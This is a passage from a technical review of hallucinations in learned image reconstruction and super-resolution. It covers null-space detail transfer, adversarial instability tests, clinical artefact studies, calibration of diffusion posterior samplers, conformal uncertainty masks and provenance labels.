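The results also depend heavily on $\mathcal{M}$, and nobody can list every realistic brain scan, so Iagaru and colleagues use a collection of known images. This can make the diameter too small but never too large. Half of this estimate is still a valid lower bound, but the full estimate is not a reliable upper bound because the collection may lack images that would increase the diameter. It is also hard to check that a network's outputs are realistic, and no general method guarantees it.

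### Experiments on digits, brain scans and satellite images

The simplest experiment used handwritten digits shrunk to a third of their width. Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network at three noise levels, leaving out the digits 1, 3 and 4. Without noise, no two digits in the collection gave the same small image, so the kernel size was zero. The network did not hallucinate in the first 100 test images, even on digits it had never seen. With noise, it did hallucinate, in one case turning a 4 into a 9, and the higher noise level caused more hallucinations.

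For MRI, they simulated an eightfold acceleration on more than 16,500 brain images. The automatic search found no two images with measurements similar enough for noise to explain the difference, so they built the alternatives by hand. They cut a detail out of one scan, kept only its null-space part and blended it into another scan, which hardly changed the second scan's measurement.

Researchers added blood vessels to one scan, removed them from another, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the brain) in a third, and added a cyst to the pineal gland in a fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic, but when a U-Net reconstructed them from their measurements, none of the changes appeared. If the cyst had been real, the network would have missed it.

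Much of a larger mass, by contrast, would have registered in the measurement, and its null-space part alone looked quite unlike the original mass. A method consistent with the healthy scan's data could not have invented that mass. Consistency therefore protects against some false lesions, and this kind of test can help show which ones.

Iagaru and colleagues also swapped the ventricles in 2,000 scans to compare the network's errors with the floor. They dropped scans for which the two reconstructions differed too much, which removed cases where the network had detected the swap and left 1,686. The errors were usually above the floor but of the same order of magnitude. The test could not have disproved the floor, since no output can be close to both versions of a scan, so the result only shows how near the errors came to it.

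The satellite experiment used a diffusion model that sharpens Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. Buildings in good condition could produce almost the same low-resolution image as buildings in poor condition, so no method could tell them apart from that image alone. An attempt to remove a group of houses only blurred them, because houses that size affect the measurement. If a method's output is consistent with the low-resolution image, a viewer can therefore trust that the houses it shows are there, but not that their condition is shown correctly.

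Here the automatic search did work, after Iagaru and colleagues cut the images into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 metres across. The model's errors were close to the floor, which suggests that its outputs were near the middle of the possible images, like (5, 5). However, small patches lack context, so the search returned farmland as an alternative for a patch in the middle of a forest, which is possible but unlikely.

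### Networks that react too strongly

Stability can be a fault in this theory, but so can its absence. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT by searching for tiny changes to an image that would greatly change its reconstruction. For a network $f$, one version of the search looks for the change $r$ that maximises

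$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(Ax + Ar) - f(Ax)\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|^2.$$

The first term rewards a large effect on the output, and the second keeps the change small.

One of the six was Deep MRI, the heart-scan network that Schlemper and colleagues built with five data-consistency layers. In the tested version, these layers restored the recorded coefficients exactly. Even so, a change too small to see produced false features that a doctor might not recognise as artefacts, and a somewhat larger one made the image almost unrecognisable. Because of the consistency layers, the false features must lie almost entirely in the coefficients the scanner skipped. The same change did not affect an older method without a trained network, so the measurement still contained enough information for a stable reconstruction.

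Antun and colleagues also added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. Deep MRI preserved them well, although its training images contained nothing similar. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost them completely, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them. A third test varied the amount of data given to five of the networks. Only Deep MRI kept improving with more data, and three others got worse. The consistency layers may have helped Deep MRI in this test, but so may its training on many different sampling patterns.

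These tests do not show how often such failures happen in practice. The search had full access to each network, and Antun and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand. Ordinary scanner noise is random and may rarely resemble the worst case. The researchers say that only large statistical tests can show how often the failures occur, and that each network would need its own tests.

One response is to add noise to the training data, which Genzel, Macdonald and März recommended in 2022, according to Iagaru and colleagues. Adding noise can make a network less sensitive, but a network that becomes too stable meets the second condition for detail transfer. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that training with noise does not by itself protect against hallucinations. It may sometimes help by making the network less accurate, since a method transfers only details that it reconstructs accurately elsewhere.

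### Artefacts and diagnoses in clinical scans

The 2020 fastMRI challenge tested learned reconstruction on clinical data. The organisers used 7,299 brain scans and held back the full data for 894 of them (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). Radiologists then judged how well the reconstructions showed disease. Iagaru and colleagues report that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinated structures. In one example at fourfold acceleration, some non-winning entries turned a distortion in the scan into what looked like blood vessels.

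Hakim, Rohner and colleagues studied Deep Resolve Boost, a learned MRI reconstruction method, in routine practice. Iagaru and colleagues quote the study's results for accelerated scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of sequences (the different kinds of image taken in an MRI examination), and unchanged or better than in the standard scan in 95.7%. Yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and existing ones became more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly outlined.

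A general quality rating can therefore stay high while new artefacts appear in most of the images. Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but these figures do not fully support that claim, because "artefact" also covers visible streaks and distortions that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy. The accelerated scans also recorded less data, so the network may not have caused every new artefact.

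An artefact is an error in the image. It causes a false diagnosis only if a reader takes it for disease and nothing else in the examination corrects the mistake. In two of Hakim and colleagues' patients, the accelerated images had false signals in the temporal lobes that could have passed for disease. Other images from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions, so a reader could avoid a false diagnosis. A missed diagnosis can occur without any visible artefact, as the vanished cyst shows.

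Several reader studies are more reassuring. *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients* compared learned and standard scans in 38 patients. One reader reported more artefacts with the learned method, but diagnostic confidence was higher and the scan took 22% less time. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a study of 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. Learned and conventional MRI were interchangeable on most quality measures, and readers were again more confident with the learned images.

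Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, tested the detection of brain metastases with three readers and 47 patients. Super-resolution improved detection, but the study compared it with another learned reconstruction, so it doesn't measure the risk of using a learned method instead of a conventional one.

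A false detail that looks like real anatomy gives readers no reason to doubt it, so their confidence is weaker evidence of safety than detection is. A direct test would compare diagnoses from both kinds of scan with an independent reference, such as a biopsy or follow-up, and count false and missed findings separately.

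## Uncertainty maps made from repeated samples

An uncertainty map combines many reconstructions of the same measurement into one picture that shows where they differ. If twenty reconstructions differed over a cyst, a reader would have reason not to trust any one of them.

### From samples to a map

To make a map, run a sampler $K$ times on the same measurement with fresh random noise each time. Then compute the mean and standard deviation of the outputs at each pixel $i$:

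$$m_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{x}_i^{(k)}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\hat{x}_i^{(k)} - m_i\right)^2}.$$

The display shows $s_i$ as brightness or colour, either beside the image or laid over it.

With the two-pixel camera, a correct sampler returns (2, 8) half the time and (8, 2) the other half. Over many draws, the mean approaches (5, 5) and the standard deviation approaches 3 at each pixel. A sampler that always returns (8, 2) gives a standard deviation of 0, so the viewer sees a sharp picture that is wrong half the time and a blank uncertainty map. A sampler trained on nine copies of (8, 2) for every (2, 8) would give a mean of (7.4, 2.6) and a standard deviation of 1.8. The real uncertainty is 3 at each pixel in all three cases. The map shows the sampler's spread, which equals the real uncertainty only if the sampler draws from the right distribution.

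Even with a correct sampler, an uncertainty map can be unreliable if it is made from too few draws. Two draws from the two-pixel posterior are identical half the time, which leaves the map blank. For a bell-shaped distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with 10 draws and 10% with 50. Capturing rare structures takes more draws. If a lesion belongs in 5% of posterior samples, there is a 19% chance that none of 32 draws will show it.

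### What a pixel map hides

Suppose another sampler ignored the camera's reading and set each pixel to 2 or 8 independently. It would return (2, 2), (2, 8), (8, 2) and (8, 8) equally often. The mean is still 5 and the standard deviation still 3 at each pixel, so its map is identical to the correct one, even though half of its outputs contradict the measurement.

The difference lies in how the pixels vary together. In the correct posterior, one pixel rises by as much as the other falls, so their sum is always 10. With independent pixels, the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.2. A doctor could not work out the uncertainty in a region's total brightness from a per-pixel uncertainty map.

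A lesion causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. If it covers 100 pixels, is 50 units brighter than its surroundings and appears in one sample out of ten, the standard deviation at each of those pixels is 15. Independent noise with the same standard deviation would produce the same patch on the map, even if no sample contained a lesion. If the lesion appeared in only one sample out of a hundred, the standard deviation would drop to about 5, so a rare but dangerous possibility can look fainter than harmless doubt about texture. Showing several of the samples helps, as does counting how many contain a lesion.

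### Ambiguity, noise and model error

Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, ask what the spread consists of. For a linear forward operator they write each signal as a measured part $\alpha$ and a null-space part $\beta$. The measurement carries information about $\beta$ only through $\alpha$, so the variance of $\beta$ splits into two terms:

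$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\beta \mid \alpha)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[\beta \mid \alpha]\right),$$

where the outer average and variance run over the values of $\alpha$ that are plausible given $y$. The first term is the ambiguity that would remain if $\alpha$ were known exactly. The second is uncertainty about $\alpha$ that carries over to $\beta$.

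To illustrate both terms, suppose the two-pixel world also contains the image (9, 3), whose average is 6, and a noisy reading leaves averages of 5 and 6 equally likely. Let $\beta$ be the left pixel minus the right pixel, divided by 2. If the average is 5, $\beta$ is −3 or 3, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. If the average is 6, $\beta$ is always 3, so its variance is 0. The first term is the mean of the two variances, 4.5, and the second is the variance of the two means, 2.25, for a total of 6.75. A noiseless sensor would remove the second term, leaving a variance of 9 if the average were 5 and 0 if it were 6.

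A spread map from an ordinary sampler mixes the ambiguity with the effects of noise. It does not measure the learned model's error, because it is computed entirely from the model's own samples. The spread includes mistakes that vary between samples but misses those that all the samples share. Guo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which diffusion methods with comparable reconstruction quality gave qualitatively different variances. When two samplers give such different variances for the same scan, at least one must be wrong, but the maps do not show which.

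Guo and colleagues use two networks in sequence to inspect the ambiguity separately. A range model estimates $\alpha$ from the measurement, and a generative null model then draws samples of $\beta$ for that $\alpha$. The method is related to the null-space network of Schwab and colleagues, which adds a single fixed correction instead of drawing samples. On test images, Guo and colleagues can give the null model the true $\alpha$ and map the spread of its samples, which keeps measurement noise out of the map. In a Gaussian test with 32 measured and 64 hidden dimensions, the variance of the samples was on average 0.985 times the true variance. This test only checks a simple distribution, and the map still shows each pixel's variance separately.

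### Testing calibration

A single scan can't show whether a sampler's spread is right. *Simulation-based calibration* uses many simulated cases with known answers:

1. Draw a true signal from the prior and simulate its measurement.
2. Draw a set of samples from the sampler for that measurement.
3. Compute one number, such as total brightness, for the truth and for every sample, and record where the truth ranks.

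Over many repetitions, a correct sampler places the true value at every rank among its samples equally often. If the samples are too close together, the true value falls too often at the lowest and highest ranks. For a Gaussian posterior, a sampler with half the correct standard deviation gives 90% ranges that contain the true value only 59% of the time.

A wrong sampler can also pass a coverage test. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, a sampler could ignore the reading and draw from the prior. Its 90% range, from −1.64 to 1.64, would contain the truth in exactly 90% of cases overall, but only about 31% of the time when the reading is 4. A sampler can therefore have good coverage on average but poor coverage for the patient being scanned.

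Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, tested three diffusion samplers on signals for which Gibbs sampling could draw accurate posterior samples efficiently. Each signal was a sequence of 64 values, made by adding up random jumps from a known distribution. The four tasks were to remove noise, undo a blur, fill in missing values after each value had been kept with a 40% chance, and recover the signal from some of its frequencies.

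Zach and colleagues tested DPS, DiffPIR and DPnP. DiffPIR refits its clean estimate to the data at each step, while DPnP alternates between sampling a denoising problem and sampling signals that fit the data. For each of 1,000 test signals per task and jump distribution, they drew 50 samples and ranked them from highest to lowest true posterior density. They counted the test signal as covered if it was at least as probable as the 45th sample. A correct sampler should cover about 90% of signals. The table gives the range of coverage over the four tasks when each sampler used an accurate denoiser, computed by Gibbs sampling, instead of a trained network.

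| Distribution of jumps | Gibbs reference | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.89–0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.67 |
| Laplace | 0.90–0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Student-t, 2 or 3 degrees of freedom | 0.89–0.92 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom (very heavy tails) | 0.89–0.91 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.02–0.92 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Bernoulli-Laplace (some jumps exactly zero) | 0.86–0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31–0.41 |

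Values near 0 mean that the samples cluster around the most probable signals. A value of 1.00 is no better than 0, since a sampler could achieve it by always returning very improbable signals. The problem persisted with the accurate denoiser, so training the network better would not be enough to fix it.

A coverage of zero may correspond to a smaller error on the map than the figure suggests, because the test checks all 64 values together. If a Gaussian sampler had the right mean but a standard deviation 20% too small in every direction, its coverage on this test would be about 0.11, although ranges for single values would still contain the truth 81% of the time. If the standard deviation were 30% too small, the joint coverage would fall below 0.01.

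Zach and colleagues tuned the samplers, using trained denoisers, to minimise the error of the average output. When DiffPIR used a trained denoiser to deblur signals with Gaussian jumps, its average output had an error only 0.07 dB above the best possible, but its coverage was 0.00. PSNR alone would therefore not have shown that its spread was wrong. Tuning for coverage might have produced better spreads, but the benchmark did not test this.

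*Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) compares several diffusion methods for filling in regions of dead cells in a calorimeter, an instrument that records the energy of particles from a collision. Raj and Esha treat each event as an image of 24 by 64 cells and, for one of the best methods, vary the dead region from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. They draw the "true" events from the same diffusion model that supplies the prior, so the prior is correct by construction and any miscalibration must come from the sampler. This also means the test cannot detect a mismatch between the diffusion model and real collisions.

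This kind of test requires a lot of computation. Each sample takes 8,000 denoising steps, because the model's developers had found that shorter runs distorted the high-energy tail. A map made from 50 such samples would need at least 400,000 network evaluations for one event. The samplers in the benchmark of Zach and colleagues took 1,000 steps per sample, or 50,000 for 50 samples.

### Why diffusion samplers get the spread wrong

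DPS uses a single estimate $m$ in place of all the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one. If the measurement noise has covariance $\Sigma_y$ and the possible clean images have covariance $C$, a Gaussian approximation would allow a mismatch between $y$ and $Am$ with covariance

$$\Sigma_y + A\,C A^{\mathsf T}.$$

DPS leaves out the second term, which is large early on, when the noisy image still gives little information about the clean one. In practice, users replace the theoretical weight on the mismatch with a constant $\zeta$ that they tune for each problem. The spread of the samples then depends on that setting as well as on the data.

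Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compared this method and two Gaussian approximations with the correct distribution at every step. They did so by replacing the prior with a finite collection of its samples. Each sample $x^{(i)}$ then gets a weight that depends on how well it explains the measurement:

$$w_i = \frac{p(y \mid x^{(i)})}{\sum_j p(y \mid x^{(j)})}.$$

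For a reading of 5 in the original two-pixel world, (2, 8) and (8, 2) each get a weight of one half. Adding the right amount of noise to the weighted collection gives its posterior at any stage of the diffusion process. With 4,096 samples, this approach was more accurate than the three methods for most of the process but deteriorated near the end, so it works better as a diagnostic than as a sampler.

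The Gaussian approximations tended to overestimate the spread when the prior had several separate clusters. Some samples drifted so far from the measurement that the prior dominated, and they ended up in clusters the measurement had ruled out. A map made from such samples would show uncertainty about something the data had already determined. These failures occurred with a linear operator, a posterior with a single peak and the exact prior score (the gradient that a diffusion model normally has to learn), so neither a difficult measurement nor poor training caused them.

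With nonlinear operators, DPS missed some peaks of the posterior and gave others the wrong weight. Tuning $\zeta$ helped in some cases, but too large a value could make all the samples collapse onto one peak, which was sometimes a hallucination. The uncertainty map would then be nearly blank even though the image was false. Burns and Fridovich-Keil used small synthetic distributions, so their experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often with real scans.

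### Training for calibration

Conformal methods adjust the stated ranges after training. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, change the sampler itself. Their models learn from pairs of images and measurements. For each pair, the added loss picks a reference point in the space of images and finds the share of samples that lie closer to it than the true image does. If the model is right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $F_\psi(\alpha)$ be the fraction of pairs whose share is at most $\alpha$ when a rule $\psi$ chooses the reference points. The loss, called TARP-CvM, is

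$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}_{\psi} \int_0^1 \left(F_\psi(\alpha) - \alpha\right)^2 d\alpha.$$

With one fixed reference point for all measurements, a model that ignores the measurement and returns the prior would pass. Using a rule that makes the point depend on the measurement is still not enough, because errors can cancel in the average. Suppose two measurements are equally likely and, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the fractions are 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Their average is 0.5, which matches $\alpha$. Another rule might give 0.6 and 0.4, which also average 0.5. Using the original rule for the first measurement and the new rule for the second gives 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.55 and reveal the error.

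Remy and colleagues therefore split the measurements at random and use different reference points on the two sides. They prove that, if the densities are continuous and positive, the loss is zero only when the model matches the true posterior for almost every measurement. The proof applies to the ideal loss, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for training on finite batches.

They fine-tuned diffusion models for three problems: inverse scattering, MRI and fluid flow. They judged calibration partly with a separate score called Mira, which is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. The original models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and more standard training didn't help. TARP-CvM brought all three within the range expected of a calibrated model. Two alternative losses, which reward samples for being near the truth and different from one another, did so only for fluid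 flow.

The improvement is less complete than the Mira scores suggest. Remy and colleagues also measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage, which can't exceed 0.5. For inverse scattering, it was still 0.28 after training with TARP-CvM, compared with 0.35 for the better alternative. For MRI, one alternative had a smaller gap than TARP-CvM, although its Mira score still indicated overconfidence.

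Better calibration made individual samples less accurate, because a sample's expected squared error includes the variance of the samples as well as the error of their mean. A model can therefore raise the PSNR of individual samples by reducing their spread, without improving their mean. TARP-CvM widened the spread by 15% to 58% and lowered the PSNR of individual samples by 0.35 to 1.9 dB. The PSNR of the mean did not change for inverse scattering or fluid flow and fell by 0.8 dB for MRI. The wider spread may partly compensate for errors in the mean, in which case the map would show some model error.

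Calibration can depend on the number of sampling steps. Training passed gradients back through a sampler with 20 steps. With 100 or 500 steps, the models for inverse scattering and fluid flow stayed calibrated, but the MRI model became overconfident again and scored worse than a model trained without the new loss. Remy and colleagues suspect that part of the MRI correction had compensated for the coarseness of the 20-step sampler. They advise calibrating at the number of steps used in practice. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to that number, so this part of the training would take about 25 times as much computation at 500 steps as at 20.

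## Uncertainty displays with a coverage guarantee

Conformal methods provide calibration without retraining the model. They take any available uncertainty score and use a *calibration set* (held-out cases with known answers) to find a threshold at which the display's average error meets a stated target. In the original version, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, the output is a set of possible answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee from whether the set contains the truth to graded errors, such as the share of a tumour that a display misses.

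### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a display flags every pixel whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Choose a loss. Here it is the share of an image's wrong pixels that the display fails to flag. If 40 pixels are wrong and the display flags 30 of them, the loss is 0.25. An image with no wrong pixels has a loss of 0.
2. Compute the average loss $\hat{R}_n$ over $n$ calibration images at every threshold.
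3. Correct the average for the finite sample, using the largest possible loss $B$, which is 1 here.
4. Choose the least cautious threshold at which the corrected average is no more than the target $\alpha$:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With nine calibration images and a target of 0.2, the figures might look like this:

| Flag scores above | Share of pixels flagged | Average loss | Corrected average |
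|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.35 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.127 |

The plain average would allow a threshold of 3, but the corrected average requires a threshold of 2, so the display flags 30% of the pixels instead of 12%.

The correction counts the next image as a tenth case with the worst possible loss, which is 1. If we knew the losses for all ten images, we could choose the least cautious threshold at which they averaged at most 0.2. If the images come in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the ten, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 0.2. The real procedure uses 1 for the unknown tenth loss, so its threshold is at least as cautious, and extra caution never increases the loss. With only three calibration images, the correction alone would be 0.25, so the display would have to flag everything.

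Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They set a target of 0.1 for the average share of a polyp that the outline missed, and used 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 0.0987.

The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but a poor score makes the display useless. If a sampler for the two-pixel camera always returns (8, 2), its spread is zero at both pixels, so a threshold can only flag both or neither. Flagging neither gives an average loss of 0.5, because half the images are wrong. To meet a target below 0.5, the display must flag every pixel of every image.

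The argument also fails if extra caution can increase the loss. The average error among unflagged pixels can increase this way, because flagging an accurate pixel raises the average for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which can make the display very conservative.

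Two later papers offer other remedies. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound of $\alpha$ plus an excess that depends on the number of thresholds and calibration images, so choosing among more thresholds requires more images. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from the stability of the chosen threshold when one more case is added to the data. A loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious ensures this stability, but other losses may also allow it.

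### Confidence masks for super-resolution

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models*, use conformal risk control to divide an enlarged photograph into trusted and untrusted regions. The trusted region $M$ contains every pixel whose uncertainty score is at most $t$. The score comes from the variance of several outputs, which they compute over small neighbourhoods and then blur, so that an edge misplaced by a pixel or two does not distort it. The loss is the largest error anywhere in the trusted region, and calibration chooses $t$ so that

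$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p \in M} D_p(\hat{x}, x)\right] \le \alpha.$$

Here $D_p$ is the difference between the output and the true image around pixel $p$, on a scale from 0 to 3. Shrinking the trusted region cannot increase the largest error inside it, so the loss meets the condition on caution. With $B = 3$, a target of 0.1 requires at least 29 calibration images.

The size of the trusted region depends heavily on the choice of $D_p$. A pixel difference compares colours, either at single pixels or after blurring. For a semantic difference, a person marks the places where the output differs from the true image, and $D_p$ is 1 at those places and 0 elsewhere. The largest value of $D_p$ in the trusted region is then 1 if the region contains any marked pixel and 0 otherwise, so a semantic target of 0.1 allows at most 10% of images, on average, to have a marked difference there.

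| Target $\alpha$ | Untrusted share, pixel difference | PSNR in trusted region (dB) | Untrusted share, semantic difference | PSNR in trusted region (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 43% | 30.2 | 77% | 32.8 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 28.6 | 73% | 32.7 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 26.8 | 60% | 31.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 26.8 | 50% | 30.9 |

With a target of 0.2, the pixel mask marks the whole image as trusted because the largest colour error already averages 0.14 without a mask. The same target limits colour error for the pixel mask but the frequency of visible differences for the semantic mask. Adame and colleagues also report that colour errors for the semantic masks average 0.03 at a target of 0.1. This is a good result for colour, but it doesn't test whether people would find differences in the trusted regions.

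An earlier method by Kutiel and colleagues gives each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. Adame and colleagues construct a counterexample to its stated guarantee and point out that its calibration does not account for the finite sample size.

### Failure masks for endoscopy

A mask can meet its target by marking almost the whole image as untrusted. This happened when Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, applied the method of Adame and colleagues to enlarged endoscopy images with a limit of 22 dB on the worst trusted pixel. To reduce the untrusted region to 20% of the image on average, they had to relax the limit to about 15 dB, which more than doubles the permitted error.

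Their own masks have two settings. The failure level sets the error above which a pixel counts as wrong. At 22 dB, this is about 8% of the full brightness range. The target $\alpha$ limits the share of wrong pixels that the mask misses. A small network predicts the error at each pixel from features the super-resolution model has already computed, so it needs no repeated samples and can run during a procedure.

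Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu tested the masks on robotic surgery images and diagnostic videos of the gut, over 100 random splits into calibration and test videos. The results at 22 dB were:

| Task | Missed at a 10% target | Image covered | Missed at a 5% target | Image covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, twofold enlargement | 10.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Surgery, fourfold enlargement | 9.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
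| Diagnostic video, fourfold enlargement | 10.2% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The masks were small and the miss rates close to their targets, though some were slightly too high. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the calibration pools the erroneous pixels from all the images and bases the finite-sample correction on the number of pixels. Pixels from the same video tend to be wrong together, so they are not separate cases in the sense the proof requires. The printed formula also subtracts the correction instead of adding it, but with so many pixels the difference is negligible.

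Each calibration for surgery used only about 10 videos. If each video counted as one case, the correction would be about 1/11, or 0.09. That would use up nearly all of a 10% target, and a 5% target would force the mask to cover everything. Pooling also gives little weight to a video with few wrong pixels, so the mask could miss all of that video's wrong pixels and still meet its target.

The masks typically marked reflections, smoke artefacts, over-smoothed patterns and incorrectly reconstructed blood vessels. But a faint false vessel with a brightness error below 8% would not count as a failure at 22 dB, so the guarantee would not apply to it.

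### Intervals, directions and objects

Pixel intervals give each pixel a range that should contain its true value. Like spread maps, they don't capture how pixels vary together, so for the two-pixel camera the ranges of 2 to 8 also allow (2, 2) and (8, 8). If the guarantee lets 10% of pixels fall outside their ranges, a lesion that covers 1% of the image could lie entirely outside them. Adame and colleagues consider intervals unintuitive for users. A mask is easier to read, but it doesn't show what else an untrusted region might contain.

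The *principal components* of a posterior are the directions in which its samples vary most, so they can capture pixels that change together. The two-pixel camera's posterior has only one, $(1, -1)$. A display could offer a slider along it from (2, 8) to (8, 2), with the range set by calibration. Every position would fit the reading, but only the two ends would be possible images.

A semantic summary describes an object instead of pixels, for example by giving a range for a tumour's volume. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu cite conformal work on volume estimates in 3D medical images and on semantic uncertainty in CT. The volume range could give a doctor a direct answer, but it wouldn't reveal a false detail elsewhere in the scan.

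One could also show examples from the conformal set itself. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Harris, 2026) moves a starting image along the gradient of its score until it reaches the edge of the set. If the score is the distance from a prediction of (5, 5), the edge can be a circle that passes through (2, 8) and (8, 2), but also through (2, 2) and (8, 8). A start at (4, 6) ends at (2, 8), while a start at (6, 6) ends at the impossible (8, 8). The coverage guarantee means that the set usually contains the truth, but its other members may be unrealistic. Harris applied the method to problems such as precipitation maps and hurricane tracks.

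### Individual patients and new scanners

Conformal guarantees hold on average over new cases and random choices of calibration set. In the polyp test, the missed share had a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits, so many splits probably exceeded the target of 0.1.

An average can also hide poor results for a group of patients. Suppose a display misses 5% of the wrong pixels in the 95% of patients with common anatomy, and all of the wrong pixels in everyone else. The average loss is 0.0975, which meets a target of 0.1. Calibrating separately for each group would help, but only if the groups are known in advance and each has enough images.

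The guarantee also does not apply to each region of an image. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) compares uncertainty maps for lung CT and brain MRI from patients who had two scans. Two of the maps lost most of their information inside the region that had changed between visits, often the region a doctor most needs to assess.

A change of hospital or scanner can break the guarantee. Suppose nine out of ten images at one hospital are (8, 2), and the software always returns (8, 2). A display that flags nothing has an average loss of 0.1, so with enough calibration images it meets a target of 0.15. At a second hospital, where (2, 8) and (8, 2) are equally common, its average loss is 0.5. Every reading is still 5, so the measurements would not reveal the change. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to distribution shift, but here the second hospital would need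 some true images to detect it.

Adame and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a different problem, in which some calibration images come from the model's training data. If 200 of 1,000 do, the guarantee for a target of 0.1 weakens to 0.125. New images must still come from the same population as the other 800.

### How clinicians use uncertainty maps

There is little published evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions with these displays. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) believed that their study, *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, was the first to examine how showing segmentation uncertainty affects oncologists' behaviour in a clinical setting. The study concerns software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, not image reconstruction, and its uncertainty map has no conformal guarantee.

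Four experienced oncologists corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with a coloured map of the disagreement between ten networks. Three were faster with the map, by 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient (14% to 33%), while the fourth estimated the same time for both rounds.

For the prostate, the map's main effect was in areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels (3D pixels). Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to direct attention to areas of high uncertainty. There was no clear trend for the rectum. The one oncologist who did not find the map helpful had the largest change in ratings.

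Fewer edits could mean that the oncologists stopped making unnecessary changes, or that they overlooked errors. The study can't distinguish between these because it measured changes to the software's outlines, not their accuracy against an independent reference. The round with the map always came second, so practice may also explain some of the time saved. One comment from the oncologists was that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas, even where the outline needed correction.

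*Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) describes a reader study of artificially generated contrast-enhanced images. Readers saw each image beside the real scan, with an uncertainty map, and reported whether the map changed their confidence and what they would do next. These answers can show that the map influences readers, but not that it makes their diagnoses more accurate.

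Rogowski and colleagues cite a study in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a two-level display of uncertainty to a continuous scale. That preference supports using masks, but a mask could also encourage the kind of reliance seen with the prostate outlines. If the mask's coverage guarantee failed at a new hospital, the errors it missed would be in the areas that readers check least.

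## Labels on generated content

A label records where content came from, whereas a confidence mask estimates where an output is likely to be wrong. Suppose the two-pixel camera's software turns a reading of 5 into (8, 2). An accurate label would attribute the average to the camera and the contrast to a model. The software would attach the same label to (2, 8), although only one of the two images is right. If (8, 2) were nine times as common as (2, 8), a good uncertainty map would show less uncertainty, but the label would stay the same. If the camera were miscalibrated and read 6, the error would be in the average, which the label would not mark as generated.

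### What a label can claim

The simplest kind of label names a tool. For example, "Edited with AI tools" applies to the whole file and is the same whether the tools removed a dust spot or invented a face.

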